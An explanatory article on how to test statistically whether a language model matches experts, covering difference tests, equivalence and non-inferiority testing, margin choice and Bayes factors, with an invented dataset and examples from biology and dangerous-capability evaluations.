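# Statistical tests for claims that a language model matches expert performance

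## What it means to say that a model matches experts

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers test these models, and in difficult subjects they often compare a model's score with those of specialists. If the model's score is close to theirs or higher, people usually say that it "matches experts" or performs "at expert level". Those phrases can refer to several different statistical claims, and a set of scores may support one without settling another.

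The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats the tasks and scoring rule as a stand-in for some wider ability. For example, the benchmark GSM8K uses grade-school word problems, scored by exact match of the final answer, to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A human baseline consists of the scores of people who took the same test, and an expert baseline uses specialists.

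Dangerous-capability evaluations look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. AI companies publish the results in model reports, also called model cards or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), points out that companies cite these results to support claims about how risky a model is. A loose use of "expert level" can therefore influence a safety decision.

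### How people make the claim

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks covering molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity, with ten independent runs per benchmark. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Justen also found that several models "match or exceed expert-level performance" on other benchmarks, including the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

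Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the wording is still typical. "Twice the score" is a claim that the model is better, and by how much. "Match or exceed" combines two claims without specifying which holds for which model. Justen also found that scores on some of the benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, and suspected errors in the benchmark data. If the answer key contains errors, a model and an expert can get similar scores partly because neither can score any higher.

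Other uses are looser. *Edustories* (2026) compares models with education experts at predicting how real classroom cases turned out, and calls its best model's performance "near-expert". That model's accuracy was 0.580 and the experts' ranged from 0.573 to 0.642, so "near-expert" here means level with the weaker experts. McCaslin and colleagues mention model reports that claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

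Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) is harder to interpret. It reports that the company's current models "perform on par with human experts" on a benchmark of 99 questions about real biological datasets. Up to five specialists tried each question, and Anthropic counted the 76 questions that at least one of them answered correctly as human-solvable. The panel as a whole scores 100% on those questions by definition, but any single member may score much lower. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Whether that score matches expert performance depends on whether it is compared with the panel's score or an individual specialist's.

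A match on one test also may not carry over to another. For *EuroExec* (2026), human experts spent more than 4,000 hours assessing six leading models on 413 questions about executive decisions in European business. Even under a generous definition of "solved", the best models barely solved half of the questions, while human experts solved over 90%. Public discussion tends to leave out such details. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites "model Y surpasses human experts on MMLU" (a broad multiple-choice knowledge test) as the kind of headline that shapes the views of policymakers and investors.

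### A small dataset, and five things "expert level" could mean

In an invented example, a model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly. Five experts each answer 20 of another 100 questions from the same pool, and together they get 58 right. The model is 4 percentage points ahead.

The example also needs a margin, the largest gap that would still count as a match for the purpose at hand. Here it is 10 percentage points. Researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the scores, and their choices vary a lot. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses 10 points because its designers allowed the same tolerance when they set the puzzles' difficulty. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of models on the American law-school admission test, uses 2 points for a set of 1,037 questions. It drops that margin for an official test of 77 questions, which is too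 short to show that a gap is that small.

Let $D$ be the true gap, meaning the model's accuracy minus the experts' accuracy over the whole pool of questions, including those not drawn. The observed gap of 4 points is an estimate of $D$. With a margin of 10 points, "expert level" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| The test detected no difference | The data do not speak clearly against $D = 0$ |
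| The gap is negligible | $D$ lies between −10 and +10 points |
| The model is not meaningfully worse | $D$ is above −10 points |
| The model is better | $D$ is above 0 |
| The model beats a stated share of experts | The model's accuracy is higher than that of, say, 80% of individual experts |

Unlike the others, "the test detected no difference" describes what happened in a study and leaves open how large $D$ is. Worse studies are also more likely to produce this result. With five questions a side, a test would miss almost any gap, and an evaluator could report "no difference" between a specialist and a moderately good guesser.

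With enough questions, a test can also detect a real difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* provides an example, though it compares languages rather than models and experts. It compared each model's accuracy on Korean and English puzzles and detected a difference for four models, in every case 4.8 points or less. Its equivalence test, which checks whether a gap is smaller than the margin in both directions, found the two languages equivalent for all 12 models it covered. The paper describes the four models as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

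The next three claims in the table overlap. A model is not meaningfully worse than the experts if it is better or if the gap is negligible. A model that is truly one point ahead is both better and negligibly different. A model that is truly 30 points ahead is also not meaningfully worse, but calling that a "match" would understate its lead.

The claim about a share of experts requires each expert's score, not just the average. Suppose four of the five experts got 13 of their 20 questions right and the fifth got 6, for a total of 58. The model, at 62%, beats the expert average of 58% but loses to the four experts who scored 65%. If the experts instead got 8, 12, 12, 12 and 14 right, the total is still 58, but the model beats four of the five. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made a claim of this type when it placed a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile" of the experts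 who had taken its virology test, meaning above every one of them.

### The statistical terms

All tests of these claims start from the fact that 62 and 58 are partly luck, since another draw of questions from the same pool would have given different scores. The calculations at first treat the 200 answers as independent, so that getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. That is a generous assumption for five people who answered 20 questions each, since a strong expert will tend to be right repeatedly, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

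The standard error measures how much a score would typically change if the same test-taker answered a new set of questions. For a proportion $p$ of correct answers to $n$ independent questions, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 4.9 percentage points for both the model and the experts. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 6.9 points, which is larger than the observed gap of 4 points.

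A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The common method extends the range 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives −9.6 to +17.6 points for the gap. The 95% is not the probability that this particular range contains $D$.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from a hypothesis as the observed data, if that hypothesis were true. The hypothesis might be, for instance, that $D$ is exactly zero. A small p-value, by convention below 0.05, counts as evidence against the hypothesis. A large p-value does not show that the hypothesis is true, though many claims of "no difference" treat it as if it did.

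These ideas belong to classical statistics, which assigns probabilities only to data. Bayesian statistics also assigns them to hypotheses. The prior is the probabilities that someone assigns to hypotheses or values before seeing the data. For example, a person who knows nothing about the model might consider every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely.

The posterior is those probabilities updated with the data. With that flat prior, 62 correct answers out of 100 give a posterior centred near 62%, with 95% of the probability between roughly 52% and 71%. Anyone who accepts the prior can legitimately say that the model's accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

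A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A BF10 above 1 favours a difference, and its reciprocal, BF01, favours no difference when it is above 1. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, so someone who starts at even odds and gets a BF01 of 4 ends at 4 to 1 in favour of no difference, a probability of 80%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual standard error formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), give error bars that are too small when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred questions. The same caution applies to anything calculated from the standard error. The invented dataset falls below that size, with 100 questions a side, but the effect here is slight. A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe that handles small samples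 better gives an interval for the gap of −9.4 to +17.2 points, close to the range above. The problem is worse with a few dozen questions, or with scores near 0 or 100%.

### How often anyone runs a test

Academic papers on language-model benchmarks seldom use statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 expert reviewers coding the papers. They were studying construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. They found that 16.0% of the benchmarks used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. A paper that gave error bars but ran no test would count toward that figure, so the share that ran tests may be lower.

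The same review found that 32.4% of the benchmarks compared models with a human baseline. Bean and colleagues do not report how many of these also used statistics. Even if every benchmark that used statistics had a human baseline, about half of the human comparisons would have had no uncertainty estimate or statistical test, and the true share is probably higher.

The decimal places in these figures mean little, because when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies build and release without peer review. Model reports use many of these benchmarks, so the 16.0% is weak evidence of how company evaluators work.

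### Which mistake costs more

The harm done by a wrong test result depends on how the claim will be used. Suppose a company sells a model to laboratories as a substitute for a specialist's advice. Wrongly concluding that the model matches experts makes the product look better than it is and leaves the customers with bad advice, while the opposite error loses the company some sales.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, by contrast, a false "does not match" is usually the worse error, because the company may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. A false "matches" also does harm, because it leads to unnecessary restrictions. McCaslin and colleagues write that governments and outside experts need good evidence to avoid both "excessive" and "insufficient" caution.

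A single company can face both situations with one model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biological research, separates tests of "beneficial capability" from tests of risk. The tests of beneficial capability include a benchmark on real laboratory protocols, on which the new model scored 63.2% and its general-purpose predecessor 55.8%. The risk tests cover much the same skill, using other questions about finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI compares those results with thresholds for severe harm and treats the skill as a reason for access controls.

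This affects which claim someone should have to prove. A seller should have to show that the model is not meaningfully worse than the experts. For a safety team, the reassuring claim is that the model *is* meaningfully worse, which in the invented example means $D$ is below −10 points. Failing to prove a match is not enough to show this.

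## Testing for a match: no difference, equivalence and non-inferiority

The most common way to compare two scores is a difference test, which starts from the hypothesis that the true gap $D$ is exactly zero. In the invented dataset, the model is 4 points ahead of the experts and the standard error of the gap is 6.9 points, so the observed gap is 0.58 standard errors from zero. If $D$ were zero, chance would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 56% of the time (a p-value of 0.56), so an evaluator would report "no significant difference".

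This does not show that the model matches the experts, because 100 questions a side are too few to detect most gaps that matter. The observed gap is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 13.6 points. If the model were really 10 points worse than the experts, the observed gap would vary around 10 points from study to study and would reach 13.6 only about 30% of the time. In the other 70% of studies, the difference would not be significant.

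That 30% is the test's power, the probability that it succeeds if the true gap is the assumed size. Researchers often plan for 80%. With 100 answers per side, a difference test reaches 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 19 points.

People make this mistake in many fields. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from a single psychology journal. Almost all of those articles based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

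### A trial that found no significant difference

A recent biosecurity trial shows how much uncertainty such a result can leave. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). For eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The statistical problem is the same as when comparing a model with experts, although this trial compared novices with and without a model.

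The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three. A one-sided test of whether the language-model group did better gave a p-value of 0.759.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its power. They calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

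Other results from the trial point towards some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. This 13.5-point difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.059). The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a Bayesian analysis that pooled the tasks, the language-model group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, because of the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

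They conclude that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This correctly describes what happened in the trial, but the data don't establish it as a claim about what the models can do, because both intervals include an increase of two and a half times.

One of the trial's organisers wrote in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial supports part of that change. Forecasters had expected 27% of the language-model group to finish and only 5.2% did, so novices with mid-2025 models evidently found the work much harder than expected. But there were only nine successes in total, too few for a good estimate of how much the models helped.

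### The two one-sided tests

To show that a model matches experts, an evaluator has to assume that the gap between them is large enough to matter, then check whether the data rule that out. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). It comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may want to show that the body absorbs a new formulation as well as an old one.

With a margin of 10 points, TOST works as follows on the invented dataset.

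1. Assume that the model is worse by the full margin, so $D = -10$. The observed gap of +4 is 14 points away from that, or 2.02 standard errors. A gap this high or higher would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.02), so the test rejects the assumption.
2. Assume that the model is better by the full margin, so $D = +10$. The observed gap is 6 points below that, or 0.87 standard errors. A gap this low or lower would occur about 19% of the time (p = 0.19), so the test does not reject the assumption.
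3. Conclude that the two are equivalent only if both tests reject. Here one of them fails, so the data do not establish a match.

The overall p-value is the larger of the two, 0.19. Each test can still use a threshold of 0.05, because $D$ cannot be both above +10 and below −10. At most one rejection can therefore be a mistake, so the chance of wrongly declaring a match is at most 5%.

TOST passes exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end. For the invented dataset, the interval runs from −7.4 to +15.4 points, so TOST fails because the upper end is outside the margin, even though the lower end is inside it.

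*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compares TOST with the practice it replaced, which was to run a difference test and accept a null result as evidence of equivalence if the study had an estimated power of 80%. In the invented example, about 377 answers a side would give a difference test 80% power to detect a 10-point gap. The test would still miss a true 10-point gap in 20% of studies, and each miss would count as a match, an error that TOST limits to 5% of studies.

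Treating a non-significant difference as a match also penalises large studies. With 10,000 answers a side, a model 1.5 points behind the experts would fail to "match" them because the gap is statistically significant, but it would easily pass TOST.

Lakens points out that a difference test and TOST together can end in four ways. A gap can be equivalent and not significantly different from zero, or significantly different and not equivalent. It can also be both significantly different and equivalent, like the small gaps between Korean and English puzzles in *NOLLI*, or neither, which Lakens calls "undetermined". The invented dataset is undetermined because it does not show either that the model and the experts differ or that they match.

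People can also misread a failed equivalence test as proof of a difference. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could replace one member of a group of human annotators without changing how well the group agreed. TOST showed equivalence on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on a set of fact-checking labels (p = 0.155). They say that this reveals "important task-dependent differences". But the second result shows only that the data did not rule out a meaningful change in agreement. There may have been such a change, or the sample may have been too small to rule it out.

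### How much data a match needs

With 100 answers a side and accuracies around 60%, no result could pass TOST at a 10-point margin. The 90% interval extends 11.4 points to either side of the observed gap, so it would exceed the margin even if the model and the experts got the same score. An evaluator could have calculated this before collecting any data. Identical scores would pass only with about 130 or more answers a side, and at 130 almost any observed gap would still fail.

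For a reasonable chance of success, the standard error has to be much smaller. Suppose that $D$ really is zero. TOST passes when the observed gap stays at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin on both sides. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the observed gap may stray too far in the other 20%, which is 10% in each direction. A normal distribution leaves 10% beyond 1.282 standard errors. The margin therefore has to equal 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93, standard errors. With $n$ answers a side, accuracy $p$ and margin $m$, this gives

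$$n = \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{m^2}$$

At 60% accuracy, a margin of 10 points requires about 411 answers from each side. A margin of 5 points requires about 1,644, because halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

These numbers assume that the model and the experts perform equally well, which is the most favourable case. If the model were truly 4 points ahead, 411 answers per side would give only about a 54% chance of passing, and 80% power would require about 820 per side. The required number of answers grows faster as the true gap approaches the margin.

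*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* compares each of eight models with itself under three different prompts, not with human test-takers, and uses a margin of 2 percentage points. The 77-question official test is too short for that margin, because each question is worth 1.3 points and two extra mistakes exceed it.

On the larger set of questions, none of the eight models showed a significant overall difference between prompts. In the equivalence tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their comparisons, while the two smallest models passed none. The difference tests alone would make all eight look equally stable. The small models may be just as stable, but their scores, at around 57% and 63%, are noisier than scores near 99%, and 1,037 questions were too few to show equivalence.

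Developers who claim equivalence seldom meet these requirements. For example, compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, and developers often say that the compressed model performs as well as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 such claims from papers, model cards and software documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and five reported too little for a reader to check them at all. The sample is small, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

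Singh also shows that giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed. The random choice of questions then affects both scores alike, and the number needed depends on how often one model is right where the other is wrong. For compressed models on MMLU, this happens on about 14% of questions. At that rate and a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that an evaluation needs 2,164 shared questions, compared with 7,727 for each model if they answer separate sets.

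The saving is real, but the question counts are too low. Singh's formula uses a z-value of 0.84 where Lakens's uses 1.28, because Singh's allows for a miss in only one direction. If there is no true gap, 2,164 questions would give about 60% power, not the stated 80%, which would need closer to 3,000.

Using the same questions for both sides may help less when comparing a model with experts than when comparing a compressed model with its original. A compressed model mostly gets the same questions right as the original, but a model and a specialist may get quite different questions wrong. If the model and the experts in the invented example had answered the same questions and their mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on about 48% of them, and sharing the questions would not reduce the number needed. If that happened on only 20%, about 171 questions would be enough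 for a 10-point margin.

Two test-takers can also get equal scores by answering different questions correctly. Singh compared 1,707 pairs of scores from compressed and original models and found 145 pairs with identical accuracy. In 128 of those pairs, the two models got different questions right. An equivalence test on accuracy can show that two test-takers make about the same number of mistakes, but not that they make the same mistakes.

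### When the model is far ahead

Suppose a stronger model answers 90 of the test's 100 questions correctly, against the experts' 58. The gap is 32 points, with a 90% interval from about 22 to 42, so the model clearly fails the equivalence test. That result is correct, because the model is far ahead of the experts. But an evaluator who used equivalence as the test for danger would get the same result, "not equivalent", for this model and for one that scored 20%.

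The METR post notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A dangerous-capability evaluation should test whether the model is at least about as good as the experts, since any lead over them increases the concern.

The appropriate test is therefore non-inferiority, which uses only the first step of TOST. A model passes if the test rejects the hypothesis that it is worse than the experts by the margin or more, and there is no limit on how much better it may be. The model with 62 correct answers passes at the conventional threshold (p = 0.02), so the same data that fail to show a match are enough to show that it is not meaningfully worse.

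| Hypothesis to rule out | What ruling it out would establish | p-value | Ruled out at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D = 0$ | The model and the experts differ | 0.56 | No |
| $D \le 0$ | The model is better | 0.28 | No |
| $D \le -10$ | The model is not meaningfully worse | 0.02 | Yes |
| $D \ge +10$ | The model is not meaningfully better | 0.19 | No |
| $D \ge -10$ | The model is meaningfully worse | 0.98 | No |

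Equivalence requires ruling out both $D \le -10$ and $D \ge +10$.

The pass is narrow and depends on treating the 200 answers as independent. If some experts are consistently stronger than others, the true standard error is larger. A standard error of 9 points instead of 6.9 would make the test fail. Luck also played a part, because a study of this size would pass only about 42% of the time if the model and the experts were truly level. Raising that to 80% would take about 297 answers per group, fewer than the 411 needed for equivalence because only one direction matters.

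A safety team would find the claim in the last row of the table reassuring. To establish it, the whole 90% interval has to lie below −10. If the experts score 58 out of 100, the model would have to score 36 or lower to establish that claim, and 60 or higher to pass the non-inferiority test. A score from 37 to 59 establishes neither claim.

That band is very wide, and a company could easily treat a result inside it as good news. A model with 50 correct answers fails the non-inferiority test, and the company might then report that the evaluation "did not find expert-level performance". That would be true, but the model's 90% interval runs from about −20 to +4 points, so it could be slightly better than the experts. With 411 answers a side, the band shrinks to about 11 points, and observed gaps between roughly −15.6 and −4.4 points are still undecided.

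### Where the margin comes from

All of these verdicts depend on the margin. The easiest choice is a round number of percentage points, but how lenient that is depends on the experts' accuracy. If experts score 90% and the margin is 10 points, a model can make almost twice as many mistakes as they do and still count as a match.

Low scores cause the opposite problem, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference in success rates. The trial would therefore pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin, even though the data are consistent with language models having doubled the success rate. When only 6.6% of people succeed without help, a 10-point difference is far too large to call negligible, and a margin on the ratio of the success rates would make more sense.

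*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) shows that the conclusion can depend on the margin. The paper compares a small language model of that name with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on 500 questions that test whether an answer sticks to a supplied document. GPT-4o scored 73.5% and Humains-Junior 72.7%. The 90% interval for GPT-4o's lead extended up to 4.1 points, so the models are equivalent at a margin of 5 points but not at 3. The paper's subtitle claims "GPT-4o-Level" accuracy without stating the margin.

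The reasons given for choosing a 5-point margin are weak. One is that the leading models on the benchmark's public ranking are spread over about 10 points, from 78% to 88%. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are only 4.6 points apart on that ranking, so the gap between two leading models would count as no difference.

The paper also justifies the margin by citing measurement noise, since GPT-4o had scored 78.0% in an earlier run on 100 questions and 73.5% on the 500. Noise is a reason to collect more data, and the confidence interval already accounts for noise from the choice of questions. If noise also widens the margin, a less reliable test makes equivalence easier to claim. The 73.5% is also one of the two scores being compared, so at least part of the justification came after the results, although the paper describes the margin as pre-specified.

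Evaluators can instead base the margin on how much experts differ from one another. This is appealing because a model that stays within the range of qualified people seems to deserve the label "expert level". Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, developed such a test for software that detects seizures in newborn babies' brain recordings. The task has no objective answer key. Experts mark the seizures by eye and often disagree.

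The test uses Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The researchers first calculate the agreement among the human experts on many random resamples of the data. The margin is the average of those values minus their 2.5th percentile. The researchers then replace each expert in turn with the software and measure how much the agreement changes. The software passes if, in at least 95% of resamples, the average change across the experts is either a drop smaller than the margin or no drop at all.

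Kljajic and colleagues designed this to replace a rule under which software passed if the 95% interval for the change in agreement included zero for at least one expert. That rule has the same flaw as claiming a match from a non-significant difference test, because a small, noisy study gives a wide interval that easily includes zero.

A detector published in 2019 failed the new test. The lower limit for the change in agreement was −0.176, well below the allowed −0.077. An earlier validation study, using a different criterion, had reported that the detector was non-inferior to experts. The detector did pass one of the alternative tests, which requires only that two confidence intervals overlap.

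In simulations with 30 annotators, some accurate and some not, the new test scored 96% to 99% at telling them apart, on a measure that gives more weight to groups with many accurate annotators. A lenient version, which passes anyone who can stand in for at least one member of the group, scored about 66%, the same as a test that passes everybody.

The new test also has a weakness, because its margin depends on the amount of data as well as on the experts. The margin is based on how much the experts' agreement varies between resamples, so a smaller set of recordings would widen it even if the experts disagreed no more than before.

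The invented dataset has a similar problem. If the five experts got 8, 12, 12, 12 and 14 of their 20 questions right, the standard deviation of their scores is about 11 points. But luck alone would produce about as much spread among five people of equal ability, because each answered only 20 questions. A margin of 11 points would therefore reflect how short the test was.

The best way to set a margin is to consider how large a gap must be to matter in practice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, in which patients with back pain mark its intensity on a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same when the difference reaches 9 millimetres, so smaller differences can count as negligible. For a model sold to laboratories, the equivalent would be the number of extra wrong answers a laboratory could tolerate before the model's advice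 stopped being worth having.

Such a number is harder to find for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator would need to know how far a model's score could fall below the experts' before its help stopped making a serious difference to someone trying to cause harm. Researchers could eventually learn this by running trials like the one by Hong and colleagues with models of different ability, but a single trial with nine successes is not enough.

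Whoever sets the margin may have an interest in the result. A wide margin helps a seller show that a model is not meaningfully worse than experts, while a narrow one helps a company show that its model is meaningfully worse, and so safe to release. In the invented example, a model has to score 36 or lower to show that it is meaningfully worse at a margin of 10 points, but 44 is low enough at a margin of 2.

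Lakens suggests that researchers who have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has enough power to examine. With 100 answers a side, that is about 20 points here, and the invented dataset would pass. This approach is useful in basic research because it makes the limits of a study explicit. It would not work as a definition of expert level, because a model that was truly 15 points below the experts would fall within the margin, and an evaluator who collected less data would get an even wider margin.

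Choosing the margin after seeing the scores removes the protection altogether. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether giving the same facts to an old and a new version of language models that grade research proposals would bring their scores closer together. The estimated effect was 0.06 standard deviations. They also report "exclusion bounds" from equivalence testing, which exclude effects of 0.143 or larger, roughly the upper end of the 90% interval. This is a fair summary of what the data rule out, but it cannot show that the effect is negligible, because nobody had said beforehand that 0.143 would be negligible.

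Any dataset will pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. For the invented dataset, the smallest passing margin is about 15.4 points, so an evaluator who had already seen the scores could claim that the model matches experts "within 16 points" and cite a significant TOST result. The 5% limit on false claims applies only when the margin could have turned out to be too small for the data to pass.

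## Bayesian tests of difference and equivalence

Unlike a difference test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against the hypothesis that a model and the experts are equally accurate. A value near 1 favours neither that hypothesis nor the alternative.

To calculate a Bayes factor, an evaluator has to turn each hypothesis into a prediction. This is harder for "the accuracies differ" than for "the accuracies are equal", since a gap of 1 point and a gap of 90 points are both differences. The evaluator needs a prior that gives each size of gap a probability, and the result depends on that prior.

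### The Bayes factor for equal accuracy

The simplest prior on accuracy is flat. If the two accuracies differ, this prior applies separately to the model and the experts, so each of the 101 possible scores from 0 to 100 is equally likely for either one. The probability of the pair of scores in the invented dataset, 62 and 58, is therefore 1/101², or about 0.000098.

If the accuracies are equal, both sides share a single unknown accuracy $\theta$, and together they give 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones. Averaging over all values of $\theta$ gives

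$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{equal})=\binom{100}{62}\binom{100}{58}\int_0^1\theta^{120}(1-\theta)^{80}\,d\theta=\frac{\binom{100}{62}\binom{100}{58}}{201\binom{200}{120}}\approx 0.00048$$

Here $\binom{100}{62}$ is the number of ways to choose which 62 of the 100 questions are right. Dividing the probability under equal accuracy by the probability under a difference gives the Bayes factor:

$$\text{BF}_{01}=\frac{101^2\binom{100}{62}\binom{100}{58}}{201\binom{200}{120}}\approx 4.9$$

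The data are about five times more probable if the accuracies are equal than if they differ. Someone who started at even odds would now give equal accuracy a probability of about 83%.

This is consistent with the failed TOST on the same data, which showed only that the data could not rule out gaps of 10 points or more. The Bayes factor compares a gap of zero with all other gaps, weighted by the prior, and this prior puts much of its weight on large gaps. Two accuracies drawn at random from 0 to 100% are 33 points apart on average. The observed gap of 4 points makes gaps of 40 or 60 points very improbable, which greatly reduces the support for the hypothesis of a difference.

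The data are much weaker evidence against moderate gaps. An observed lead of 4 points is about equally probable whether the model's true lead is 0 or 8 points, because 4 is halfway between them. The data are only about 1.7 times more probable with no gap than with a true lead of 12 points. A BF01 of 4.9 is therefore compatible with a difference that an evaluator would care about.

Bayes factors can also be informative with small samples. If the model and the experts each got 6 out of 10 questions right, BF01 would be 2.0, which is weak evidence that they are equally accurate. A non-significant difference test on the same 20 answers would provide almost no evidence either way. Evidence for exact equality grows slowly, though. If both scored 60%, BF01 would be 5.8 with 100 questions each and about 18 with 1,000, so ten times the data would only roughly triple it.

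### How the prior changes the result

An evaluator may reasonably think, before seeing the data, that a gap of 60 points is unlikely. The evaluator can express this belief using odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The model's odds are 62/38 and the experts' are 58/42. Dividing the model's odds by the experts' and taking the natural logarithm gives the log odds ratio, which is about 0.17 here and would be zero if the accuracies were equal.

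The evaluator can give the log odds ratio a normal prior centred on zero. The prior's standard deviation sets the size of the gap expected under the hypothesis of a difference. The table shows approximate results for three standard deviations, and its second column converts each one into accuracy for experts who score 60%.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Model's accuracy if it is one standard deviation ahead | BF01 | Probability of equal accuracy, from even odds |
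|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 1 | 80% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% | 5.9 | 86% |

The data are the same in every row. A wider prior on the difference puts more weight on large gaps that did not occur, so equal accuracy looks better by comparison. BF01 grows without limit as the prior widens. A standard deviation of 5 would give a BF01 of about 15, although hardly anyone expects gaps that large. An evaluator who wants to report a match could therefore get stronger evidence by choosing a vague prior.

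The form of the prior matters as well as its width. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares the two main Bayes factor tests for proportions. The more popular one gives each group an independent prior, by default the flat prior used above. The other puts normal priors on the average log odds and on the log odds ratio, each with a default standard deviation of 1. In this log-odds test, learning that one group has a low success rate makes a low rate more likely in the other.

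They applied both tests to 39 null results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. The median BF01 was 12.30 with independent priors and 4.79 with the log-odds test. The results differed most when success rates were very low or very high. For two groups of 100 that both score 50%, BF01 is 5.70 with independent priors and 3.67 with the log-odds test. If both groups score 0%, or both score 100%, the values are 50.75 and 1.40, in the same order.

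This happens because the tests make different assumptions about gaps near the ends of the scale. With independent priors, a large gap is still likely under the hypothesis of a difference after the first group scores 0%, because the second could score anywhere from 0 to 100%. A second score near 0% then looks like strong evidence of equality. The log-odds test assumes smaller percentage-point gaps at the extremes, because moving from 5% to 10% is a much larger step on the log-odds scale than moving from 50% to 55%. Two scores of 0% are then roughly what both hypotheses predict.

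The two tests can support opposite conclusions. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people who took a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 who took aspirin. The test with independent priors gives a BF01 of 19.78 in favour of no effect, while the log-odds test gives a BF10 of 5.36 in favour of an effect. The death rate was more than twice as high in the placebo group, but the absolute gap was only about 0.15 percentage points, which is tiny compared with the gaps that are likely under independent priors.

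Both extremes occur in evaluations of language models. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people succeeded with language models and 5 of 76 without. Independent flat priors give a BF01 of about 9.8 for these results, which looks like substantial evidence that the models made no difference. The log-odds test with its default settings gives about 1.8, which is much easier to reconcile with so few successes.

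If a model and a group of experts both answered all 100 questions correctly, the more popular test would give a BF01 of 50.75. This result may only mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a difference between them.

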